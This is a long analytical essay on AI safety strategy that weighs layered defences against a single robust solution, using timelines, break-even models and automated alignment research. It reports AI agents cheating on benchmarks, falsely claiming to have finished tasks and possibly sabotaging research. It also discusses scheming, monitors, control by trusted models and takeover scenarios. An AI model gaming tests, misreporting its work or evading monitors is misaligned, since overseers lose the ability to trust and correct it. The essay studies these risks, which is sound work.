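People who favour a single solution can answer that some arguments are less likely to be flawed than others. Reviewers can examine a short argument with few assumptions far more thoroughly than a long one. Suppose each step of an argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, each review of a step catches half of the remaining errors in it, and there is time for 30 reviews. In a 30-step argument, each step gets one review, and the chance that an error survives somewhere is 14 per cent. In a three-step argument, each step gets ten reviews, and the chance falls to about 0.003 per cent.

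The second figure is too optimistic, because reviewers tend to overlook the same mistakes, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same ones. More reviews would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate, since none of his colleagues knew about radioactivity. An argument can also look short because one of its assumptions covers a great deal. "The sensors report the true state of the world" takes up one line of a proof, but for an AI that acts all over the internet it covers thousands of separate facts. Even so, a short argument makes it easier to see which assumptions to investigate.

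Several separate arguments for the same conclusion fail only if all of them are flawed, unlike a chain of 30 steps, which breaks if any step fails. If three independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 per cent, which matches a single strong argument with that chance of a flaw. But if a shared assumption makes all three fail together 2 per cent of the time, the single strong argument is 20 times less likely to fail. OscarD's preference for the single strong argument therefore makes sense unless there is good evidence that the weaker ones fail for different reasons.

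### Arguments with more than one leg

Developers can also combine a strong argument with a different argument for the same claim. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and each line of reasoning is a leg. For example, one leg might use statistics from testing a safety system, while the other uses a mathematical verification of its design. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) applied this approach to claims about dependable systems. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compared it to running several versions of a program.

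The table uses the earlier example of an AI system with a calculated risk of one in a million, a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 per cent risk if it is. A second argument, if sound, is assumed to put the risk at one in a million too.

| Change | Total risk, about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reduce the calculated risk to one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halve the chance that the argument is flawed | 1 in 2,000 |
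| Add a second argument that is flawed 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the first is | 1 in 10,000 |
| Add a second argument that is flawed 80 per cent of the time when the first is | 1 in 1,250 |
| Add safeguards that lower the risk under a flawed argument from 10 to 1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |

The second argument in the fourth row is ten times as likely to be flawed as the first, but adding it cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000. Halving the first argument's chance of a flaw would leave a risk five times as high. The second argument helps because it still holds in most of the cases where the first one fails. If it shares most of the first argument's weaknesses, as in the fifth row, refining the first argument is the better choice. The last row shows how much ordinary layers can reduce the risk even in a plan that depends on a proof, provided they still work when the proof is wrong.

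A second safety argument reduces risk only if developers are prepared to act when it fails. Suppose 1,000 AI designs have a first safety argument that passed review, ten of them wrongly. Experts try to construct a second argument for each design and fail for nine of those ten, which alerts them to a problem. If the developers shelve the nine, one badly supported design remains among 991, and the average risk falls to about one in 10,000. If they release all 1,000 anyway, the risk does not change. The second argument may also fail for some safe designs, and shelving those is part of the safety tax.

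The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used several arguments to rule out a disaster caused by tiny black holes. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the first is that several physical theories predict that such black holes would decay at once. The second applies if those theories are wrong. Cosmic rays would create similar black holes in nature, and the collider's could be more dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not. The third covers black holes that last and have no charge. Either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

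Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind that analysis, later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of an error in the reasoning is bound to be far greater than that. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one of them, but did not want the report to be the final word. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no substantial argument for such a low figure.

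For a powerful AI system, one leg of the safety argument could be a proof that a gatekeeper blocks every forbidden action, and another could be a long record of tests. The tests might reveal that a sensor the proof assumes is working is broken. The proof would still hold if the AI had passed the tests only because it recognised them. But if both legs use the same definition of harm, a system that causes harm outside that definition will pass both. Human reviewers who judge the system's effects without that definition would add more assurance than a second proof based on it. The bottlenecks that Cappelen and colleagues describe can also be shared assumptions, since both the proof and the tests may assume that the chips work and that nobody has tampered with the results.

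Looking for objections can expose such assumptions. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses an argument from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it stands up to challenges, and what risks remain. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. Looking for objections matters most when the people who write a safety argument also want to release the system, because they may stop checking for mistakes once they reach the answer they hoped for.

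Even if safety depends on a single mechanism, several arguments may be needed to show that it is reliable. A reactor's pressure vessel has no independent backup against sudden failure. Its materials, safety margins and inspections each give a partly separate reason to believe that it will hold, and an inspection may reveal a crack in time to shut the reactor down. But none of these measures would contain the steam if the vessel burst. A single robust solution for AI would also have no backup, so its developers would need to find any fault in their reasoning before they switched the system on.

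## How do timelines and the pace of progress change the choice?

The choice between layered defences and a single robust solution depends partly on how soon someone builds an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. This section assumes that people working on safety cannot change when that happens.

### The argument from short timelines

If powerful AI is only a few years away, a research programme that needs ten years will finish too late, however good its result.

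Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who proposed the loop of audits and retraining, also thinks researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. Developing that understanding could take many years, whereas companies can improve existing methods for detecting misalignment now. In 2025, he thought developers might be within a couple of years of building models that could automate much of AI research. He did not expect companies to wait for a theory of alignment before using these models, because of competition and weak regulation. He predicts that companies' understanding of alignment will resemble today's machine learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, which he calls "humbling and disconcerting".

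Bowman argues that, at least for systems near human level, developers will reach most plausible levels of confidence more easily by building and testing bumpers than by developing a deeper science of alignment. He does not claim that bumpers will make a system safe enough to release, and he accepts that this approach largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence. Someone who insists on negligible risk could therefore agree with all his premises and still conclude that developers shouldn't build the system yet.

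In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagines an AI company telling him that it will build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow his safety plan as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research but wrote in a personal capacity, also cautiously assumes no major breakthrough in alignment, no major legislation or treaty, and no fundamentally new kind of AI. The company would therefore have only improved versions of the tools that existed in January 2025.

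The plan has two minimum goals. One is to prevent thieves or the model itself from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The other is to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully working against its developers in secret.

To meet the second goal, Hobbhahn wants developers to preserve readable written reasoning that reflects why a model acts as it does. Monitoring that reasoning would then be the main defence, with controls that work without it as the second. Those controls would come first if developers failed to preserve the reasoning, and monitoring would come second. He would accept up to double the running cost in ordinary use, and five times in high-stakes use, to keep the reasoning readable. He wants fundamental research to continue but calls solving the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" when time is short.

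Hobbhahn doubts that the plan is anywhere near sufficient, and compares it to putting brakes on a car without even considering seat belts or airbags. He also concedes that he combined the measures without strong evidence that their failures are uncorrelated. For example, he did not know whether monitors that read a model's output miss the same cases as probes of its internal activity. If they do, adding one to the other helps little, as in the beta-factor model.

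A commenter pointed out that the plan leaves out governments because it assumes they will not act in time. A plan for the same timeline could instead include explaining the risks to senior officials and helping governments prepare for emergencies. Emergency response is also a layer of defence, and it has little in common with a monitor inside a company.

The argument from short timelines also assumes that developers will install the layers they know how to build, but these can be late too, even if they need no new science. In January 2025 Hobbhahn wrote that nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work, and he wanted the most sensitive monitors on the agents that companies run internally. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning still missed the research tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

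### A break-even model

A simple model shows how likely a robust solution has to be before it is worth betting everything on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if developers have neither approach, 5 per cent if they have layers, and 0.1 per cent if they have a robust solution in time. Let q be the probability that the solution arrives in time. If everything goes into the search, the risk is

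R = 0.001q + 0.3(1 − q)

because a failed search leaves people with no protection at all. This equals the 5 per cent risk with layers when

q = (0.3 − 0.05) / (0.3 − 0.001) ≈ 0.84

Betting everything on the solution is therefore better only if it is at least 84 per cent likely to arrive in time. If layers leave a 20 per cent risk instead of 5, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Two people who agree about the prospects of guaranteed safe AI can still choose different strategies because one trusts layers more.

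The deadline affects q. Suppose the search has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each year that it continues.

| Years until powerful AI arrives | Chance that the solution arrives in time | Risk if everything goes into the search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |
| 20 | 88% | 4% |

With two years left, betting on a single robust solution is worse than using layers, even if the layers leave a 20 per cent risk. With five years left, the bet is slightly better than those layers. If the layers leave only a 5 per cent risk, the bet needs just over 17 years to match them. Short timelines therefore favour good layers much more strongly than poor ones.

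Most importantly, the model omits the option of doing both. Suppose moving a fifth of the budget from the layers to the search raises the risk that the layers leave from 5 to 6 per cent. If the search fails, the layers are still there. This mixture is better than layers alone if the smaller search has at least a 17 per cent chance of succeeding, whereas putting the whole budget into the search requires at least an 84 per cent chance. If the search takes nothing away from the layers, because a mathematician working on proofs would not otherwise have built monitors, any chance of success makes it worthwhile.

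The model also treats the layers as equally effective against every system, while Bowman expects his to weaken against AI that reasons much better than people. If layers leave a 24 per cent risk from such systems, the threshold for those systems is only 20 per cent. A developer could then sensibly rely on layers for the first human-level systems but not for their successors.

Other omitted factors weaken the case for the bet. The 0.1 per cent risk applies only if the solution is sound. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a flaw makes it useless, the threshold rises from 84 to 93 per cent. Developers also have to use the solution. If researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding it in time, but there is only a 60 per cent chance that companies will accept its safety tax, q is 54 per cent.

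### Why sudden progress is a different problem

People who expect powerful AI soon often also expect it to improve abruptly. Both beliefs make the problem seem urgent, but they affect the choice in opposite ways. Short timelines favour layered defences, because there won't be time to finish a long search for a single robust solution, while sudden jumps in capability weaken layered defences, because developers lose the chance to notice a layer starting to fail and repair it.

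Suppose a stack of layers fails 5 per cent of the time, and AI then advances in ten equal steps that each add 5 percentage points to the failure rate. If developers have time to fix half of the failures after each step, the rate rises to 10 per cent and falls back to 5 per cent each time, so it ends at 5 per cent. If all ten steps happen at once, the rate rises to 55 per cent before developers can fix anything.

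The ten steps could take two years or twenty, as long as there is time for repairs between them. Timelines matter because two years would leave only about ten weeks for each round of repairs.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives another reason to worry about jumps in capabilities. It says the most workable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The trusted models help train and monitor the stronger ones, protect critical systems from attack and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities rise quickly, the trusted models may be too far behind to do any of this well. Dung and Mai made a similar point about training methods, but Forethought's list also includes monitoring and security, so a single jump could weaken layers that otherwise have little in common.

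A robust solution would depend less on how quickly AI improves. For example, Yudkowsky has proposed an AI that suspends itself after improving by a set amount. A proof also stays valid however quickly an AI improves, though a more capable AI might find a way to make one of the proof's assumptions false.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, forecasts ranged from the following year to the middle of the century and beyond, partly because forecasters were predicting different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main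 evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes such forecasts. He says that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median in an August interview with Robert Wiblin, but could not rule out such AI within nine months. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote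 work is 2045.

These forecasts can change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding at AI companies had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A plan that suits only one date could therefore look wrong within months. Zvi rejects both plans that would take too long if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and plans with no fallback if it arrives later.

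### Four combinations of timing and pace

| Arrival and pace | Strategy it supports | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and gradual | Layers built from existing methods and repaired after each generation | Bowman, up to about human level |
| Soon and abrupt | Neither strategy works well: layers are ready first but may fail together | Lifland and colleagues; Christiano, according to Zvi |
| Late and gradual | Both: layers for each generation, and long research alongside them | Forethought, in its scenarios for 2035 and 2045 |
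| Late and abrupt | A robust solution, completed before the jump | Few forecasters |

Bowman belongs in the first row because he expects the systems of 2025 to differ from human-level AI researchers more in degree than in kind. Hobbhahn's plan starts in the first row and ends in the second. In his timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, and by 2028 companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers and software progresses extremely fast. He wants the layers to keep people safe until that point, when trustworthy AI could help with the rest of the problem.

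The second row is the most worrying. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would put humanity in an extremely bad position. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. All of them call for a pause or a slowdown, so they reject the assumption that the deadline is fixed. If it is fixed, developers could at least favour layers that need little adjustment for each new model. Physically disconnecting a computer from the internet would probably lose less of its value after a jump in capabilities than a monitor trained on the previous generation of models.

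The fourth row is unusual because late arrival and gradual progress tend to go together. Forethought gives two reasons. First, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Second, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them, and the faster of these processes will probably be automated first. An early surge in AI progress would therefore probably depend mostly on software, the fastest of the three. A late jump is still possible, for example if a new kind of AI ended a long period of slow progress. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt would then be especially relevant, though it doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

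Progress is most likely to be abrupt if AI arrives soon, which is bad for both strategies. Layers would be most needed in that case, because there would be little time to find a robust solution, but abrupt progress would be likely to make them fail. The search for a robust solution would have the most time if progress were gradual, when layers could also adapt.

Superintelligence could be safer in some ways if it arrives sooner. Forethought notes that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so acquires a deep understanding of human values. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the more likely it is to come from this kind of AI. Today's layers of defence would also suit it better, since monitors that read a model's written reasoning are useful only if models still reason in writing.

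### When to start different kinds of work

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so people have to divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who works on a distant risk may choose the wrong problem, or solve it in a way that better tools later make unnecessary. Ord thought it quite plausible that targeted research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He recommended first building up resources that remain useful whatever the risk turns out to be, such as money, influence and trained people.

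The essay also gives a reason, which Ord calls serial depth, to start specific research early. Some work has stages that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. If a proof needs five results, each taking two years and depending on the one before, it will take ten years whether ten people work on it or a thousand. Ord was less certain about this factor than about any of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

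A layer such as a filter or monitor depends on the details of the model it protects, so developers can often build it better shortly before they need it. Candidates for a robust solution appear to require more steps that must be done in order. ARC, for instance, is still studying small random networks, and would then have to extend its methods to trained networks, to leading models, and finally to models trained against its own estimates. Research like this may have to start long before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish it.

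Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a model of how to divide effort between dates. He compared the value v of a little extra work on two problems. In S, human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years. In L, it arrives later, 20 to 70 years from the time of writing. The ratio of the two values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive before the deadline. The last fraction has L on top because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 11 then helps as much as going from 100 to 110, so an extra researcher helps more on a problem with an early deadline, which will have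 had fewer researchers.

He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for the amount of work, which gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these figures, extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely. In a second model, work done now is assumed to attract more people to the same problem later. The ratio is then 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The individual estimates varied so much that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the answer.

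The ratio of probabilities now looks out of date. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the other estimates stay the same, the two models give 15 and 3, so both favour work aimed at early arrival. But the other estimates have probably changed too. Far more people now work on the safety of current systems, which reduces the value of each additional person.

Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for short and long timelines instead of one strategy for both. With little time, researchers may have to solve the problem for only some cases, based on assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive. With more time, they can look for a comprehensive approach. This resembles the choice between layers designed for current models and a solution meant to work for any system.

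The order of work matters as well as the split. Suppose powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in two years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving in twenty. The other figures come from the break-even model, with layers that leave a 5 per cent risk.

| Plan | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Search for a robust solution throughout | 7.9% |
| Build layers and never search | 5% |
| Build layers for two years, then search for eighteen | 1.7% |

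The third plan does much better because it has some protection in both cases. The plan assumes that finished layers need no further work, which is too optimistic if AI keeps improving, and that the search can start two years late without losing more than those two years. Serial depth is a reason to keep a small theory group working from the start, so that the later search has people and early results to build on.

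In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies similar reasoning to projects that take about five years to have an effect, such as writing a book. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so such a project keeps about 80 per cent of its value. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, it would probably keep less than half. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society prepare more for early arrival. But he worries that people already working on AI risk may now underrate projects that need five years or more, including foundational research. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had the opposite worry. He suspected that people avoided preparing for early arrival because they would look silly if it didn't happen.

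The best choice also depends on who is making it. Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately have the most effect on the risk of an AI takeover if powerful AI is only a few years away. It thinks funders have more effect if powerful AI is closer to ten years away, because a field needs time to absorb a lot of money. This doesn't mean funders should wait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that the community should probably be spending more now.

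### How hard alignment turns out to be

Timelines and pace do not settle the choice without a third assumption, about how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. The main risks are misuse and social disruption.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with a substantial scientific and engineering effort.
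- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

The break-even model gives a different threshold in each scenario. The numbers in the table are invented, and they assume that a robust solution leaves a risk of 0.1 per cent in every case.

| Difficulty | Risk with neither approach | Risk with layers | Chance of success needed to bet everything on a solution |
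|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.2% | 89% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 5% | 84% |
| Hard | 80% | 70% | 13% |

The choice makes little difference if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, layered defences reduce the risk so little that relying on even an unlikely solution looks better. But the same difficulty makes a solution harder to find. If a solution has only a 5 per cent chance of arriving in time, relying on it leaves a 76 per cent risk, while layered defences leave 70 per cent. Neither is acceptable. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, there is no chance of a solution. The company says its task would then be to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and to warn the world. In a slightly less pessimistic version, it might help direct the world's efforts towards safety research while AI progress stops.

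Bowman aims his plan mainly at the intermediate scenario. He expects it to help less in harder ones, but the audits could still provide evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to be much harder, and they argue in their book that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence. So Bowman and Yudkowsky would probably still disagree about strategy even if they agreed on timelines.

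Developers can look for evidence of which scenario they are in, but abrupt progress would make this harder by leaving fewer intermediate systems to study. The repeated failure of Bowman's loop would suggest that alignment is hard. Success with weaker systems is less informative because, as Anthropic warns, the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. Anthropic therefore says people should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. It has designed its own research portfolio to do the most good in the intermediate scenario, and plans to raise the alarm if the evidence points to the pessimistic one.

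## Can layers buy the time to find a robust solution?

The two approaches may not have to compete, because one could follow the other. Layers would make the first AI systems with expert-level research skills safe enough to use. Those systems would speed up alignment research, which would produce a more robust solution before anyone built superintelligence. Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines ends this way. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

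### The plan step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, set out a version of this plan in order to criticise it:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do practical alignment research, such as running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
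2. People and agents together study how to align the next, more capable generation, and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy that generation and it joins the research.
3. The cycle repeats, with agents doing more of the work each time. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for it.

Each generation of AI then only has to help align the next, slightly more capable one, so nobody has to align a superintelligence with the methods of 2026.

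Layers matter most at the start. Bowman expects his bumpers to work until AI reaches about the level of human experts, which is also roughly when it could begin to do much of the research on a robust solution. Later generations will exceed that level, so the research has to produce a robust solution before the layers stop working. The solution might be an existing candidate, such as the Alignment Research Center's estimator of rare failures, once AI systems complete the mathematics.

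### Sabotage and honest mistakes

A scheming agent in the first generation could give false evidence about the second, and every later assessment would depend on its work. Layers offer some protection, since developers can monitor the agents and have different models repeat important experiments. But sabotaged research is harder to block than a cyberattack, because the harmful output may be a slightly wrong conclusion in a long report, which a sandbox can't contain once people believe it.

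Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with what could go wrong even if no agent is scheming. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. One is deciding what to conclude from a test about a system's alignment. Since developers can't safely test for a catastrophe directly, they measure something else, such as the system's honesty, and then judge how much they can infer from it.

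Scientists have made such errors of judgement before. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could safely wait for the correction, but developers who deploy a misaligned system by mistake may not get a second attempt.

Mistakes in AI-written research may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that convinces reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. According to developer figures cited by Bowkis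 and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

The amount of research produced by AI may also mislead people. If the same model writes 1,000 studies and the average correlation between their errors is 0.2, they are worth about five independent studies, according to the formula for panels of judges. Someone who treated them as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident, even if the model carefully estimated the uncertainty in each study.

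Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on research that people can check, then rely on them to do equally good work on research that people can't. Or they could help people judge the hard tasks, for example by splitting them into easier parts or holding debates between AI systems. The first remedy depends on safe generalisation, and Dung and Mai found that six of the seven methods they examined are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The second still lacks a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. The plan can't leave all the hard problems to AI, because people must solve some of them before they can trust its answers.

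### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI agents can already do some alignment research when a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
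| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request inside a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions that someone has planted in its data |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
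| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

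The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore get 0.5. Chen and colleagues multiplied these shares across the benchmarks and took the appropriate root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

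The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The methods they selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than no treatment in almost all simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't help them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

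The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, but the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose what to measure, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them.

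A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have shared their blind spots.

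One smaller experiment came closer to the sequence plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability. Sonnet was also trying to raise the score on that particular audit, so part of the gain may not carry over to other situations.

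The study tested the kind of research that requires the least trust in the agents. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark could show whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge an agent's reasoning. They accept that the results may not extend to research without such tests. A new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

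### Will there be a gap?

The plan also needs enough time between the first AIs that can do useful research and superintelligence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be a clear gap. He expects AI to improve unevenly while many companies and countries deploy it. People may recognise human-level AI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. By the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, he expects other systems of similar power to be already in use where they can do great harm.

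Barak also thinks that AI safety, like computer security, will take defence in depth rather than a single brilliant insight, and that some of the defences have to be in place before the insights arrive. Finding a software flaw is of little use without a way to send everyone a trustworthy update. Even then, people can be slow to act. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that a file is genuine, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

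A reader replied that an AI scientist might produce many insights instead of one. That answers the objection about a single insight, but not the one about delay, because even many insights will not protect a system that is already running without them.

A simple model shows how large the gap must be. Suppose that a robust solution needs W more years of research at today's speed, and that the gap would last G years if AI kept improving at today's speed. AI then makes alignment research a times faster and the development of new capabilities c times faster. The share of the research that is finished by the end of the gap is

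(a / c) × (G / W)

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 10 years and G is 5. Without help from AI, half of the work gets done by the deadline. If AI makes both alignment and capabilities research ten times faster, the share is still half, because the deadline also arrives ten times sooner. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster but alignment research only five times faster, the share falls to a quarter.

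That last case is quite plausible. Developers can measure new capabilities easily, so an AI working on them gets quick feedback. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. METR's estimate that AI has helped roughly double Anthropic's pace suggests that c is already rising.

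### Does the work address the real problem?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, objects to the kind of research that the plan would speed up. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, he compares most current safety work to psychoanalysis. Researchers study how today's models behave in invented situations, hoping to learn about much more powerful ones, but Shapira thinks they will learn nothing useful. He argues that engineers once had to understand the quirks of vacuum tubes to predict what a computer would do, but nobody predicts a modern program by studying its transistors. Similarly, a mature superintelligence would be very good at bringing about outcomes, however earlier models behaved.

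On this view, the real problem is figuring out what a superintelligence that does what people want would look like before someone builds one that doesn't. Shapira says nobody is working on this problem at that level, and that companies study current models because doing so lets them feel they are making progress.

Shapira's argument depends heavily on the analogy with computers, as one of his readers pointed out. Training might leave lasting traces in a superintelligence's goals even if its quirks disappeared. His claim that nobody works on the general problem is also too strong, since the Alignment Research Center and the designers of Scientist AI are trying to solve it.

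Shapira also concedes that studying behaviour helps to predict what the next couple of generations of AI will do. The sequence plan needs roughly that much from current methods, because it uses them only to make the first AI researchers trustworthy. His objection is stronger against the next stage, because those researchers may never produce what a superintelligence requires if they spend their time correcting measurable faults like the ten in Anthropic's study.

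### Slowing down

If the gap is too short, developers can try to make it longer. In the last case of the model, the remaining alignment research takes two years with AI's help, but the gap lasts only six months. Pausing work on new capabilities for 18 months while alignment research continues would make up the difference. If the same pause came before AI could help, it would provide only 1.5 of the ten years' work, and 40 per cent of the total would be complete at the deadline. On these numbers, a late pause would help much more than an early one, as long as people can trust the AI and can still pause.

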